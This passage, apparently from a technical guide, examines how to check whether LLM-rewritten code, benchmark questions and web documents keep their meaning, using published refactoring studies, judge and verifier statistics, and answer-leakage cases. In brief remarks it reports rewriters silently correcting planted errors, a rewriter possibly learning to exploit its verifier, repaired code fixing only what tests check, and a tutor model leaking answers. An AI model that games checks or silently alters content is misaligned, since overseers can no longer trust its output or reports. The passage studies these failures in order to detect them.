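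Inputs that fail immediately are also weak evidence that the two versions behave the same. If 1,500 of 2,000 inputs have the wrong type and make both versions raise the same error, only 500 have tested the function's ordinary behaviour, and the 3/n bound for that behaviour is 3/500, or 0.6%. Many fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, meaning they choose new inputs according to which parts of the program earlier ones reached. This makes them better at finding differences, but the inputs are no longer independent, so 3/n is only a rough guide.

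### How often rewriters change behaviour

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) gives the most direct measurement of whether rewritten code behaves the same. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Six models rewrote Python solutions from three benchmarks: all 164 in HumanEval, 100 from MBPP, and 100 from APPS, which contains longer, complete programs. One prompt asked for faster code and the other for simpler code. Both told the model to return the original if it could not make the change safely.

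Dristi and Dwyer then fuzzed each rewrite with 2,000 inputs for a function or 1,000 for a complete program. They reused rules about valid inputs that GPT-4 had drafted and people had checked. They counted a rewrite as non-equivalent if they found a single mismatch.

| Rewriter | Released | Non-equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2024 | 22.0% |
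| CodeLlama 13B | 2023 | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 15B | 2024 | 34.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 2024 | 35.1% |

About 26% of rewrites were not equivalent to the original code, whether the model was asked for simpler or faster code. The type of program mattered more, with rates of 22.1% on HumanEval, 25.3% on MBPP and 32.1% on APPS. Across combinations of model, request and dataset, the rate ranged from 8.5% when GPT-4o simplified HumanEval functions to 51% when Codestral tried to speed up MBPP functions.

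Before calculating these percentages, Dristi and Dwyer removed 830 of the models' 4,368 rewrites (19%) because the code timed out or did not compile. Of the remaining 3,538, 933 (26.4%) were non-equivalent. Counting the 830 as failures would raise the overall failure rate to 40%, but that may be too harsh, since a correct program can also time out. An unchanged copy of the source counts as equivalent, so a model could score well without changing anything. In its split by benchmark, the paper counts 1,265 APPS rewrites after filtering, but 100 programs, six models and two prompts can produce only 1,200.

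The benchmarks' own tests missed 202 of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, or 21.7%. More tests did not obviously help. APPS averages 21 tests per problem, and they missed 22.4%, while MBPP has three per problem, and they missed 21.6%. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the program.

The same counts give a rough residual invalid rate for the existing tests. If all 2,605 equivalent rewrites passed those tests, then 2,807 rewrites passed in total, and 202 of them (7.2%) were invalid. The true rate could be higher because fuzzing also misses some differences.

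In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) asked a model to apply a long list of standard refactorings to 100 whole Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, and repeated this ten times. The paper's full title refers to GPT-4, but the model was GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version). In an average run, 84.4% of the classes passed all their tests. About 80% passed in every run and 11% never passed, so retrying helped little.

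One of the failures involves a hotel booking system. In the original code, if a guest who has booked two rooms tries to check into three, the method returns `False` and leaves the booking unchanged. The rewriter split the method into four pieces and no longer handled this case, so the new version subtracts three from two and records a booking of minus one rooms. ClassEval's tests caught the error. They cover 98% of the branches in the original classes, but as `pick` shows, tests with high coverage can still miss errors.

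Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) report a much lower figure in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*. They asked GPT-5.1, released in 2025, to make Java files more readable, then fed its output back five times for further rewriting. Of the 230 files, 154 had unit tests. Of 59,489 test results, 1,070 (1.8%) were failures, and the pass rate fell by less than a percentage point per round. The real errors were usually in edge cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally fixed one.

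A test that calls `binarySearch` fails if the rewriter has renamed the method `findIndex`, even if nothing else has changed. Peitek and colleagues therefore wrote a script that restored the old names as well as it could. Many more tests would have failed without it. They then reviewed the remaining failures by hand and excused superficial ones, such as a reworded error message. Even the original files failed some tests in their set-up, partly because some tests required a particular kind of line break.

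In a working system, a changed name can break every caller. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) examined 1,455 model-written versions of Java files from 15 open-source projects. Automatic screening flagged at least one broken caller for 7.3% of them and possible changes of behaviour in 19.9%, but these warnings are not confirmed failures. Targeted tests gave conclusive results for only 65 of the rewrites, and 60 of those passed.

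In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) also used ten real Java projects. They excluded outputs in which a detection tool found no refactoring, so a model could not raise its score by returning the original code unchanged. In the median project, 80.8% of GPT-4o's rewrites compiled and passed their tests, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet, 73.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 66.1% for StarCoder2, an open model from 2024. Of 300 failures they classified by hand, 24.3% came from misunderstood context or invented code, 15.3% from wrong or inconsistent renaming and 9% from unhandled edge cases.

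StarCoder2's failed rewrites then went through automatic repairs, including up to ten rounds in which the model saw the test failures. This raised the overall pass rate from 68.4% to 93.4%. But a model that sees the test failures may fix only what the tests check, so a pass after these rounds is weaker evidence of equivalence than a pass on the first attempt.

### Newer rewriters, and why the rates don't line up

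LintEval, published in October 2026, gives little evidence that the problem shrinks as models improve. Deng and colleagues gave each model a working program and a list of alerts from a *linter* such as Pylint, and asked it to fix the alerts without changing what the program does. Only 67.1% of the programs still passed all their tests after GPT-5.2 (released in 2025) had edited them, and 68.3% after GPT-5.4-mini (2026).

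When Deng and colleagues withheld the list of alerts and asked only for a refactoring, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate rose to 95.4%. Its successful rewrites changed slightly more lines than before, so it wasn't simply making smaller edits. Perhaps the alerts led it to make riskier kinds of change. With the list, its pass rate was also lower for programs with more than ten alerts (63.9%) than for those with only one (82.1%). Oddly, standard rule-based tools for fixing and formatting code had a pass rate of only 76.3%. Some of those failures may be due to the tools or the test set-up, which would make the models' results look worse than they are.

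*FrontierRefactor* (2026) tests newer models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra) on making whole codebases faster. It assesses separately whether the code still meets its contract and whether it runs faster. Speeding up a whole codebase is harder than rewriting single functions, so the scores wouldn't transfer directly to a dataset of functions.

Here are the main failure rates side by side:

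| Study | Rewriter | Request | What the percentage counts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | GPT-4o (2024) | Simplify or speed up Python | Rewrites that ran but differed on a fuzzed input | 18.6% |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | GPT-4o (2024) | Refactor Java | Changed code that failed to compile or failed a test, median project | 19.2% |
| Midolo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (2024) | Refactor Python classes | Classes that failed a test | 15.6% |
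| Peitek and colleagues | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Make Java more readable | Individual test results, after excusing renames | 1.8% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (2025) | Fix linter alerts | Programs that failed a test | 32.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Fix linter alerts | Programs that failed a test | 31.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Refactor, with no alerts listed | Programs that failed a test | 4.6% |

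The rates in this table were measured in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the models. The 1.8% for GPT-5.1 is the share of test results that failed, not the share of rewrites. If 100 variants have 20 tests each, 1.8% is 36 failures out of 2,000 results. Those failures could mean that 36% of the variants are bad, if each is in a different variant, or only 2%, if a bad variant fails nearly all its tests. The other rates differ in how thorough the tests were, whether unchanged copies counted as successes and what was removed beforehand. The last two rows show that changing only the request can move one model's failure rate by 27 percentage points. In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) decline to combine pass rates from different set-ups into an overall figure, which seems right.

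A developer therefore can't look up the error rate for a new job. Judging by the published rates, it could be anywhere from a few per cent to a third, which is enough to justify measuring it.

### Accepting variants into a dataset of functions

The following procedure is for functions that should behave exactly as their sources did. If the rewriter was supposed to change the behaviour, the variant needs new tests instead.

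1. Write down the valid inputs and the behaviour to compare. Then run each source function twice on the same inputs, and set aside any function that disagrees with itself, needs a network connection or fails its own tests.
2. Separate out the variants that are identical to their source apart from layout and comments. They are safe, but counting them as successful rewrites would make the rewriter look more reliable than it is.
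3. Compile and load each remaining variant in an isolated environment, and check its name and parameters. If only the function's name has changed and the specification allows that, make the old name point to the new function so that the old tests can run.
4. Run the existing tests, and reject a variant that fails any test its source passes. If the rewriter gets to see failures and try again, keep some tests back for a final check.
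5. Run both versions on the boundary values and on at least 2,000 random valid inputs, with separate copies for each version. Reject the variant at the first difference, and save the input that caused it.
6. If the function has few enough inputs, try them all. Use a solver for short functions that do only arithmetic and comparisons, if the cost of an error justifies the work.
7. Label each variant as accepted, rejected or unclear. Unclear ones include those that timed out and those for which most inputs only produced errors. In a training set, the original function can take the place of a rejected or unclear variant.
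8. Draw a random sample of accepted variants and examine them more thoroughly, with a different input generator and a human reader. If 300 turn out to contain no bad ones, the rule of three puts the residual invalid rate below about 1%.

This procedure can discard many rewrites. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, only 2,605 of 4,368 (60%) ran and showed no difference. Longer programs fail more often, so the accepted set will contain a larger share of short, simple functions than the source did. Putting the originals back in step 7 helps correct this imbalance.

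Planting errors is also a useful way to test the checks themselves. A script can take variants that seem sound, change `>` to `>=` or remove a test for `None`, and count how many damaged versions the procedure rejects. Suppose it rejects 90% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of good variants. If a fifth of the rewriter's output is bad, the residual invalid rate is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.784), or about 2.5%. The true rate could well be higher, because planted errors may be easier to catch than a rewriter's real ones.

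## Checking that rewritten questions and documents keep their meaning

A person or a model has to read a rewritten exam question to check it because, unlike a program, it can't be run on 2,000 random inputs to compare the outputs. The reader should check whether the variant means the same as the source item, whether the reference answer is still correct, and whether someone who sees only the variant could work out that answer and no other.

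A variant can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite test passages in the voices of 1,200 invented personas. In one passage, from the reading benchmark CoQA, a woman awaiting heart surgery protests that she "can hardly do dishes in return" for the meals a neighbour's mother keeps bringing her, meaning that she can't cook anything in exchange. In the rewrite, she "couldn't even do the dishes", which is about washing up. The meaning has changed, but the reference answer, "Thank you", is still correct because the question asks for the first phrase she learns in Chinese.

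The same rewrite turned "last October" into "a while back" and "Shanghai" into "China". Both changes keep the passage true but make it less specific. If a question asked when the neighbour bought her house, the correct answer would still be "last October", but the passage would no longer contain it. CoQA has 10 to 25 questions per passage, so one rewrite can remove the answers to some questions while keeping the answers to others.

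Even "Thank you" is not clearly correct after the rewrite. In both versions, the woman can already say hello in Chinese. In the source she is now learning "some more" words, which makes it fairly clear that "Thank you" is the first new one, but the rewriter dropped "more". The model under test answered "ni hao", Chinese for hello, and got no credit.

| Change | Same meaning? | Reference answer still correct? | Can a new reader reach it? |
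|---|---|---|---|
| Lena buys 3 boxes of 16 pencils, not 4 boxes of 12 | No | Yes (13) | Yes |
| "Last October" becomes "a while back" | Roughly | Yes | No |
| "How many words are in 'The dog slept all day'?" now quotes "The dog was asleep all day" | Yes, for the quoted sentence | No (6, not 5) | No |

The answer matters most when checking a rewritten test item, and a change of meaning may be harmless if it affects neither the answer nor the skill being tested. A pretraining document usually has no reference answer, so the check can only compare the content of the rewritten document with that of the original.

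### Similarity scores

The cheapest check is a similarity score. An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. BERTScore works token by token instead. Let s(x, y) be the similarity of two tokens in context, and let the source have m tokens and the variant n. Then

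R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ) and P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Recall (R) falls if something in the source has no counterpart in the variant, and precision (P) falls if the variant contains something extra. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a rewriter copies a 50-token safety warning but drops the word "not". The other 49 tokens still match their copies almost perfectly, and the closest match for "not" might have a similarity of 0.5. Recall is then 49.5/50 = 0.99, precision is about 1, and the score is about 0.995. (The real score would be slightly lower, because a token's vector also depends on its neighbours.) Changing 43,000 to 34,000 would have a similar effect. A careful paraphrase scores much lower because it replaces many of the words. The average for the web pages rewritten in *RePro* is 0.75. Any cut-off low enough to accept careful paraphrases would therefore also accept the warning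 without "not".

Cosine similarity has the same weakness, since a sentence and its negation are about the same thing. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small edits to benchmark questions to measure how much models' scores changed. They cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the original and edited questions as evidence that the edits preserve meaning. But most of the edits were minor, such as typos and stray spaces, so the texts shared most of their words. The average would hardly change if one question in fifty had lost a "not".

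A low similarity score is also hard to interpret. Different persona versions of the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.66. Truong and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of varied style, but lost content would also lower the score. Similarity scores are still useful for catching refusals, empty outputs and text about the wrong subject.

### Entailment and a second judge

A text *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the text has to accept the claim. A developer needs to check that the source entails everything in the variant, which finds anything the rewriter added. For example, "The drug may reduce the risk" doesn't entail "The drug reduces the risk", so a variant with that exaggeration would fail. An accurate summary passes this check however much it leaves out, so the developer also needs to check that the variant entails everything in the source.

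Entailment is a relation between claims, so the check needs some adapting for test questions. Truong and colleagues gave an LLM judge the rewritten passage, the question and the reference answer, and asked whether the passage entails the answer. This tests whether a reader could find the answer, but a rewrite can pass even if another answer would do equally well or the rest of the passage has changed.

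Candidate judges were tested on 77 reference answers altered by hand, for instance by adding "not", changing a number or swapping two names. A good judge should reject them all. Qwen3-32B accepted none, Gemma 3 27B accepted 13%, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 accepted 35%. By the rule of three, Qwen3-32B's true error rate on such answers could still be nearly 4%.

Truong and colleagues then used both Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B to rewrite the prompts and judge the results. The two judges agreed on about 85% of the real variants. Gemma was the stricter judge, although it had been more lenient with the altered answers. This may be because the planted errors were in the answers, whereas a rewriter's errors are in the passage. Whatever the reason, a judge's performance on planted errors may be a poor guide to its performance on real ones.

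They used the other 15% of variants, on which the judges disagreed, to compute error bars. They first calculated each score using only the variants on which the judges agreed, then recalculated it after adding a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the disputed ones. They repeated this ten times, shuffling the disputed variants each time, and took the lowest and highest scores as the ends of the bar. The bars extend about 4 percentage points below the main estimate and 2 above it.

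This is a good way to show how much the results depend on the judge, and few studies do anything like it. But the bars don't include errors that the judges share, such as broken variants that both accepted. Truong and colleagues take the lower scores to mean that their main estimate understates the harm done by unusual writing styles, but many of the disputed passages may have lost the answer, in which case any model would do badly on them.

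In the reported results, the filter kept a rewritten passage if the judge found at least 75% of its answers in the text, so a passage with 20 questions could have five that nobody could answer from it. Dropping individual unanswerable questions instead of whole passages made no meaningful difference to the results, so the averages probably don't depend much on the choice of filter. But passages kept under the 75% rule may still include unanswerable questions.

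### What an LLM judge's 99.8% covers

Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the reference answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 apply this test to 2,400 edited questions, 100 for each combination of six benchmarks and four kinds of edit: adding typos, deleting common words such as "of", merging words and splitting them. They report that 99.8% passed. Some of the five failures came from breaking up a phrase like "greater than", and others from deleting a small word that related two quantities.

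None of the 2,400 questions was a paraphrase, so GPT-5's 99.8% pass rate can't support a claim about rewriting in general. The rate may also be wrong for typos and missing words. Three experts labelled 35 questions for each combination, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94.0% of the time. If GPT-5 also flagged only 0.2% of this smaller sample, nearly all the disagreements must be questions that the experts considered damaged but GPT-5 passed. The failure rate by the experts' labels would then be at least 5.8%, almost 30 times GPT-5's. The paper doesn't report this rate, which would resolve the question.

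For paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, the check was different. Three AI experts rated each one from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o rated them as well. To compare the two, the paper uses Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The weighted version treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.678, which people usually call substantial agreement.

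This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because GPT-4o was grading its own work. About 5% of the sample also consisted of deliberately bad paraphrases, included to remind annotators what the low end of the scale meant. If the kappa includes these, they probably raised it, because they are easy to spot and count heavily in the weighting. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was only 0.447. A quality rating also doesn't measure whether the original answer is still correct, since a fluent paraphrase with one wrong number might easily get a 4. The share of paraphrases with a wrong or unreachable answer therefore remains unknown.

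### A verifier trained on human labels

Instead of prompting a general model, a developer can train a small one on human decisions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this for variants that change a multiple-choice question on purpose, for example by asking which option is *not* suitable. Comparing such a variant's meaning with the source would be pointless. Their verifier checks three criteria instead:

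- **Type compliance.** The variant makes the intended kind of change and still tests the same knowledge.
- **Label correctness.** The option marked as correct is correct.
- **Answer uniqueness.** No other option is correct too, and the wrong options are neither duplicates nor irrelevant.

One of their examples shows why uniqueness needs a separate check. The original question asks which business structure three people should adopt if they want to raise capital "by selling equity shares to the public", and the answer is a corporation. In the restated version, they merely want to attract investors by offering equity shares. A corporation is still the best choice, but the rewriter has removed "to the public", the detail that most clearly rules out the alternatives, including a limited liability company.

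The verifier is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 10,096 labelled variants. On 1,124 others, it had an accuracy of 90.2%, a recall of 94.5% (the share of valid variants it accepted) and an F1 score of 94.3%. Precision, the share of accepted variants that are valid, is the figure that matters here. F1 combines precision and recall, so we can calculate that precision was about 94.1%. Together, the three reported scores imply that about 86% of the test variants were valid, so accepting every variant would have given an accuracy of about 86%. They also imply that the verifier accepted roughly 35% of the invalid variants.

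Only about 6% of the variants the verifier accepted on that test set were invalid, because there were few invalid variants to begin with. In an earlier project that Li and colleagues built on, only 46% of the model-written candidates passed quality control. If 54% of a batch were invalid and the verifier made errors at the same rates, about 31% of the variants it accepted would be invalid.

Asking about each criterion separately and requiring three passes did worse, even though it sounds stricter. By the same calculation, that version accepted about two thirds of the invalid variants. Its one advantage is showing which criterion a rejected variant failed.

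Li and colleagues also used the verifier to train the model that writes the variants, rewarding it for each one the verifier accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 90.5% to 91.8%. The variants may have improved, or the model may have learned to produce more errors that the verifier misses. When people checked 350 of the finished variants, 86.6% met the criteria. Some of the remaining 13.4% may only have made the wrong kind of change, which is fairly harmless if the marked answer is still correct, but the paper doesn't separate these from the more harmful variants, whose answers are wrong or ambiguous.

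### Human readers

Test scores are a poor substitute for reading the variants. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 benchmark questions. They left manual checks to future work and judged the paraphrases by how 34 models answered them. The models gave more distinct answers as more paraphrases of a question were added, and average accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the fifth. Lunardi and colleagues take this as a sign that the paraphrases kept their meaning. But if each paraphrase had a one-in-ten chance of changing the question's meaning, the answers would also have become more varied with each one added, and average accuracy would still have been about the same on the first as on the fifth.

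They prompted the model to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". Items in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, often stop mid-sentence because the task is to choose the ending, so a model that followed this instruction would alter the task.

Human readers also miss things, partly because someone who has just read the source tends to fill gaps in the variant from memory, such as a missing "equally" in the pencil problem. It therefore makes sense to show annotators the variant first, without the source or the reference answer, and ask them to solve it and note any other answer they could defend. They can then compare the variant with the source. Specialist questions need specialist annotators, who are expensive.

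A strong model can do the blind solving more cheaply, but if it has memorised the original question, it may give the old answer even when the variant no longer supports it. An answer that matches the reference is therefore weak evidence that the variant is sound. A clear mismatch is more useful, and a person should look at it.

Rewriters also fill gaps and fix mistakes without flagging the changes. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FaithformBench*, using models that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They altered 12,784 steps from correct solutions to make them false, then had the models translate both versions. If a proof program could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected it. In one case, the translator changed a variable from a real number to a whole number. No whole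 number satisfied the problem's condition, so the false conclusion became trivially true.

All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently, and those that translated correct steps best did so most often. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less often. A developer could run the same test on ordinary prose by planting a mistake, such as calling Sydney the capital of Australia, in a few hundred source documents and counting how many variants still contain it.

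### Documents and the evidence from *RePro*

Web pages are too numerous for people to read, so *RePro* builds fidelity into the training of the rewriter, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. For a source x and variant x′, the rewriter's reward is

3 × [Q(x′) − Q(x)] + B + S + L.

Q is a quality score out of 5 from a small model called DataMan. B is 1 if the BERTScore is at least 0.65, S is 1 if the variant keeps the format (a list stays a list), and L is 1 if the variant is at most 1.25 times as long as the source. B, S and L are otherwise 0. Raising Q by one point counts as much as meeting all three conditions. The BERTScore threshold is also easy to meet. About two thirds of the untrained rewriter's variants already met it, and a variant with a wrong death toll would too.

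In a separate check, *RePro* lists the key points in each source and labels each one as supported, omitted or contradicted by the rewrite. Its rewrites supported 95% of the points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites from the earlier methods WRAP and ReWire.

This count only checks whether the source's key points appear in the rewrite, so it can't detect additions. One source page lists five facts about Gallipoli, the peninsula that Allied forces attacked in 1915. The ReWire version keeps all five and adds the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, three battles, Churchill's resignation and a starting date of 19 February. It could still score 100%. Another version, from a rewriter trained on the quality score alone, wrongly says the campaign started on 19 May. The naval attack began in February and the landings in April. The count would miss this error because the source gives no starting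 date for it to contradict.

The paper presents its own version of the page as strictly faithful, and that version is much closer to the source than ReWire's. But it still changes "deaths" to "casualties", which can include the wounded, and adds that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances". Listing each variant's claims and looking for them in the source would catch the addition about initial advances and all of ReWire's additions.

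*RePro* also trained students on the different kinds of text. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Training text | 400M-parameter student | 1.4B-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text only | 19.0 | 28.6 |
| With WRAP variants | 19.5 | 28.3 |
| With ReWire variants | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| With variants from the trained rewriter | 21.7 | 29.9 |
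| The same, but trained for quality only | 19.5 | not reported |

The last row is the best evidence that better fidelity caused the better scores, because removing B, S and L together lowered the smaller student's score by 2.2 points. But the excess Markdown that the rewriter produced without the format reward, or the much longer text it produced without the length reward, could also have hurt the student. The researchers trained rewriters with just one reward missing and examined their output, but they report no students trained on it. Training a student on text from the rewriter that lacked only B would have come much closer to showing whether fidelity improved the scores.

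Comparing the methods doesn't show whether preserving meaning matters, either. ReWire lets the rewriter invent content freely and still beats WRAP. With the larger student model, it also ties with ProX, which makes small edits such as deletions and can hardly add anything. Niklaus and colleagues got one of their lowest scores with a prompt that bans adding or altering details. Some restraint on the rewriter evidently helped in *RePro*, but nobody has shown that the benefit came from preserving meaning.

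### Estimating how many bad variants remain

Take the earlier example of 1,000 variants, in which the residual invalid rate was 20/875, or 2.3%:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Invalid | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

In practice the developer sees only the bottom row and has to estimate the rest by having people label a sample.

A simple random sample is an inefficient way to estimate the validator's catch rate because it contains few invalid variants. In a sample of 300, about 30 would be invalid. If the validator caught 24 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be 61% to 92%. With the other inputs fixed, the residual invalid rate would then be between 0.9% and 4.4%.

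Sampling accepted and rejected variants separately is better. Suppose annotators read 200 accepted variants and find 5 bad ones, then read 100 rejected variants and find 64 bad ones. Scaling up to all 875 accepted and 125 rejected variants gives 875 × 5/200 ≈ 22 bad variants among the accepted and 125 × 64/100 = 80 among the rejected. So about 102 of the 1,000 are bad (10.2%), and the validator catches 80 of them (78%) but wrongly rejects 45 of the 898 good ones (5.0%). The accepted sample directly gives an estimate of the residual invalid rate, 5/200 or 2.5%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. Most of the labelling effort should go to accepted variants, since four times as many labels would roughly halve the width of that interval.

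The other two estimates, the catch rate and the false rejection rate, help predict how the validator will handle a new batch, provided that its rewriter makes similar kinds of mistakes. They also help the developer decide whether to add a second judge. If a second judge has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it accepts only 4 of the 20 remaining bad variants and about 812 good ones, so the residual rate falls to 0.5%. If it misses exactly the same 20, the rate stays above 2%, and the developer may have discarded good variants without removing any more bad ones. A judge from another model family is more likely to make different mistakes, but only human labels on the variants that both judges accepted will show whether it does.

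Annotators' own errors matter most when bad variants are rare. If they wrongly mark 2% of good variants as bad, they will add about 4 false alarms to the 5 real cases in the accepted sample and nearly double the estimate. A second person should therefore re-read everything the first one flagged and some of what the first one passed. Cornish and colleagues had a reviewer check all the labels on their altered steps. Four annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of 219 such steps, and in seven of the nine disagreements the model had rejected a step that the human accepted. A judge that errs this way mostly discards good variants, which is much safer than letting bad ones through.

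## Keeping the answer out of the rewritten question

A variant can mean the same as its source item, keep the same reference answer and still be a much easier question. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, print a good example. In the source item, apples cost $3 each and oranges $5, and the question is how much John spends on 4 apples and 2 oranges. A model rewrote this in "programming form", listing the prices and quantities as variables and adding a formula:

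```
total_cost = (apple_price × apple_qty) + (orange_price × orange_qty)
```

The answer is still $22, but the original question tests whether the reader can turn a story into a calculation by matching each price with its quantity and adding the two costs. The rewritten question gives the formula, so the reader only has to compute 3 × 4 + 5 × 2.

The variant comes from a program called BenchDrift, whose validator checks whether someone who sees only the variant would reach the original answer. This is a sensible test for semantic drift, but it can't catch leakage and may even favour it, because a variant that spells out the formula is more likely to pass.

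But a leak doesn't always raise the score. Qwen3-8B got this version wrong, though it had solved a plain rephrasing of the same problem. Across eight models, rewriting problems in programming form turned 21.6% of wrong answers right and 41.2% of right answers wrong, perhaps because the format itself is harder for some models.

### How hints get in

Supplying a formula is one of several ways to give away part of a solution:

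| What the rewriter does | In the pencil problem | In a programming task |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | Adds "so that each friend has 13" | Includes the corrected line of code |
| Supplies the method | Adds "subtract the 9, then divide by 3" | Describes the steps of the fix |
| Removes a distractor | Leaves out the price of a box, if the source gave one | Leaves out an error message that points to the wrong file |
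| Points to what matters | Adds "the 9 pencils come out of the total" | Names the file, function or unusual input behind the bug |

If the rewriter removes a distractor, the reader no longer has to decide which facts are relevant, and the question may have been meant to test that. This change is easy to overlook because the rewriter adds nothing.

A rewriter often leaks the answer because its prompt included the answer, sometimes by accident. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of agents that extract figures from datasheets. The code that built the prompts copied each test record whole, including the correct value and the scoring tolerance. The developers fixed this by listing the few fields that the code could copy. They also reworded one item that stated an operating condition numerically equal to the answer. The copied records gave the answer to the model under test, not to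 a rewriter, but a rewriting prompt built from whole records has the same fault.

Even if the answer is withheld, a rewriter that can work it out may leak it. A model that never saw the reference answer could have written the variant of the pencil problem that says "so she starts with 48".

A rewriter told to clarify a problem, fill in missing details or organize it may well put part of the solution into the question. Models seem inclined to do this even without such instructions. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT, acting as a tutor, gave away the solution in 66% of conversations.

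Describing a method to a model can help it a lot, even without giving the answer. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write down reusable advice, such as counting the corners of each region when a puzzle cuts up a shape. With this advice, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 0.587 to 0.707 (out of 1) on spatial puzzles and from 0.498 to 0.675 on matching columns between tables. It gained nothing on competition mathematics, where few problems called for the techniques in the advice, or on a word-grouping game, where it already followed the most popular advice 87% of the time. So a hint helps a model that lacks the step it supplies, and the same variant can be a serious leak for one target model and harmless for another.

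### Bug reports that contain the fix

Human-written questions can leak their answers too. SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from public Python projects. The model gets the issue and the project's code and must write a *patch* (a set of edits) that passes hidden tests. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches by GPT-4 that had passed. In 82 cases (32.67%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. One issue from the mathematics library SymPy included the exact code change.

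The share was about the same in SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112 solved issues), even though people had screened that version for clear descriptions. Screening for clarity probably does little to reduce leakage, since including the fix makes an issue clearer.

These are shares of the issues the model solved. Aleithan and colleagues don't give the share for issues it failed, so we can't tell how much the leaks helped. Leaving out the 82 cases lowers GPT-4's score from 10.9% of the benchmark to 7.4%, but this assumes it would have failed all of them without the hint. The comments matter only if the model can read them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that keeping such issues may be valid if the benchmark is meant to represent work in which the discussion is equally explicit. Such issues are a flaw in a test of whether a model can find fixes from ordinary bug reports.

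Naming a file or function is a smaller leak, but it may still make the task much easier. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks and found that failure depended mostly on how scattered the necessary edits were and how large the project was, both of which make it harder to find the right place to edit. The study didn't add or remove file names, so it doesn't measure the effect of including one. Such names are common in real reports. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), 54 of 120 bug reports contain the exact name of a file or function from the correct diagnosis.

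### Task descriptions written from a patch

Many code changes have no usable bug report, so developers have a model write one. They usually give the model the patch, which is the answer.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, produced over 120,000 training tasks this way. To measure leakage, they had a model write descriptions for 509 changes from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that already has human-written descriptions. An LLM judge then checked the model's descriptions for details of the solution that the human versions didn't contain. It found some leakage in 23.0% of them, including 2.4% that gave the solution away explicitly. At that rate, about 27,600 of the 120,000 tasks would contain some leakage.

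The judge may have flagged leaks that were not there. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran automated audits for faults on the 731 public tasks of the same benchmark, and software engineers checked every flag. The engineers upheld 18 claims of leakage and rejected 26. If the same share of flags from Badertdinov and colleagues' judge were wrong, the true leakage rate would be about 9%, plus any leaks the judge missed. It would have missed any hint that the human description also contained, and Dan and colleagues counted 22 tasks whose main fault was a leak in the human-written text.

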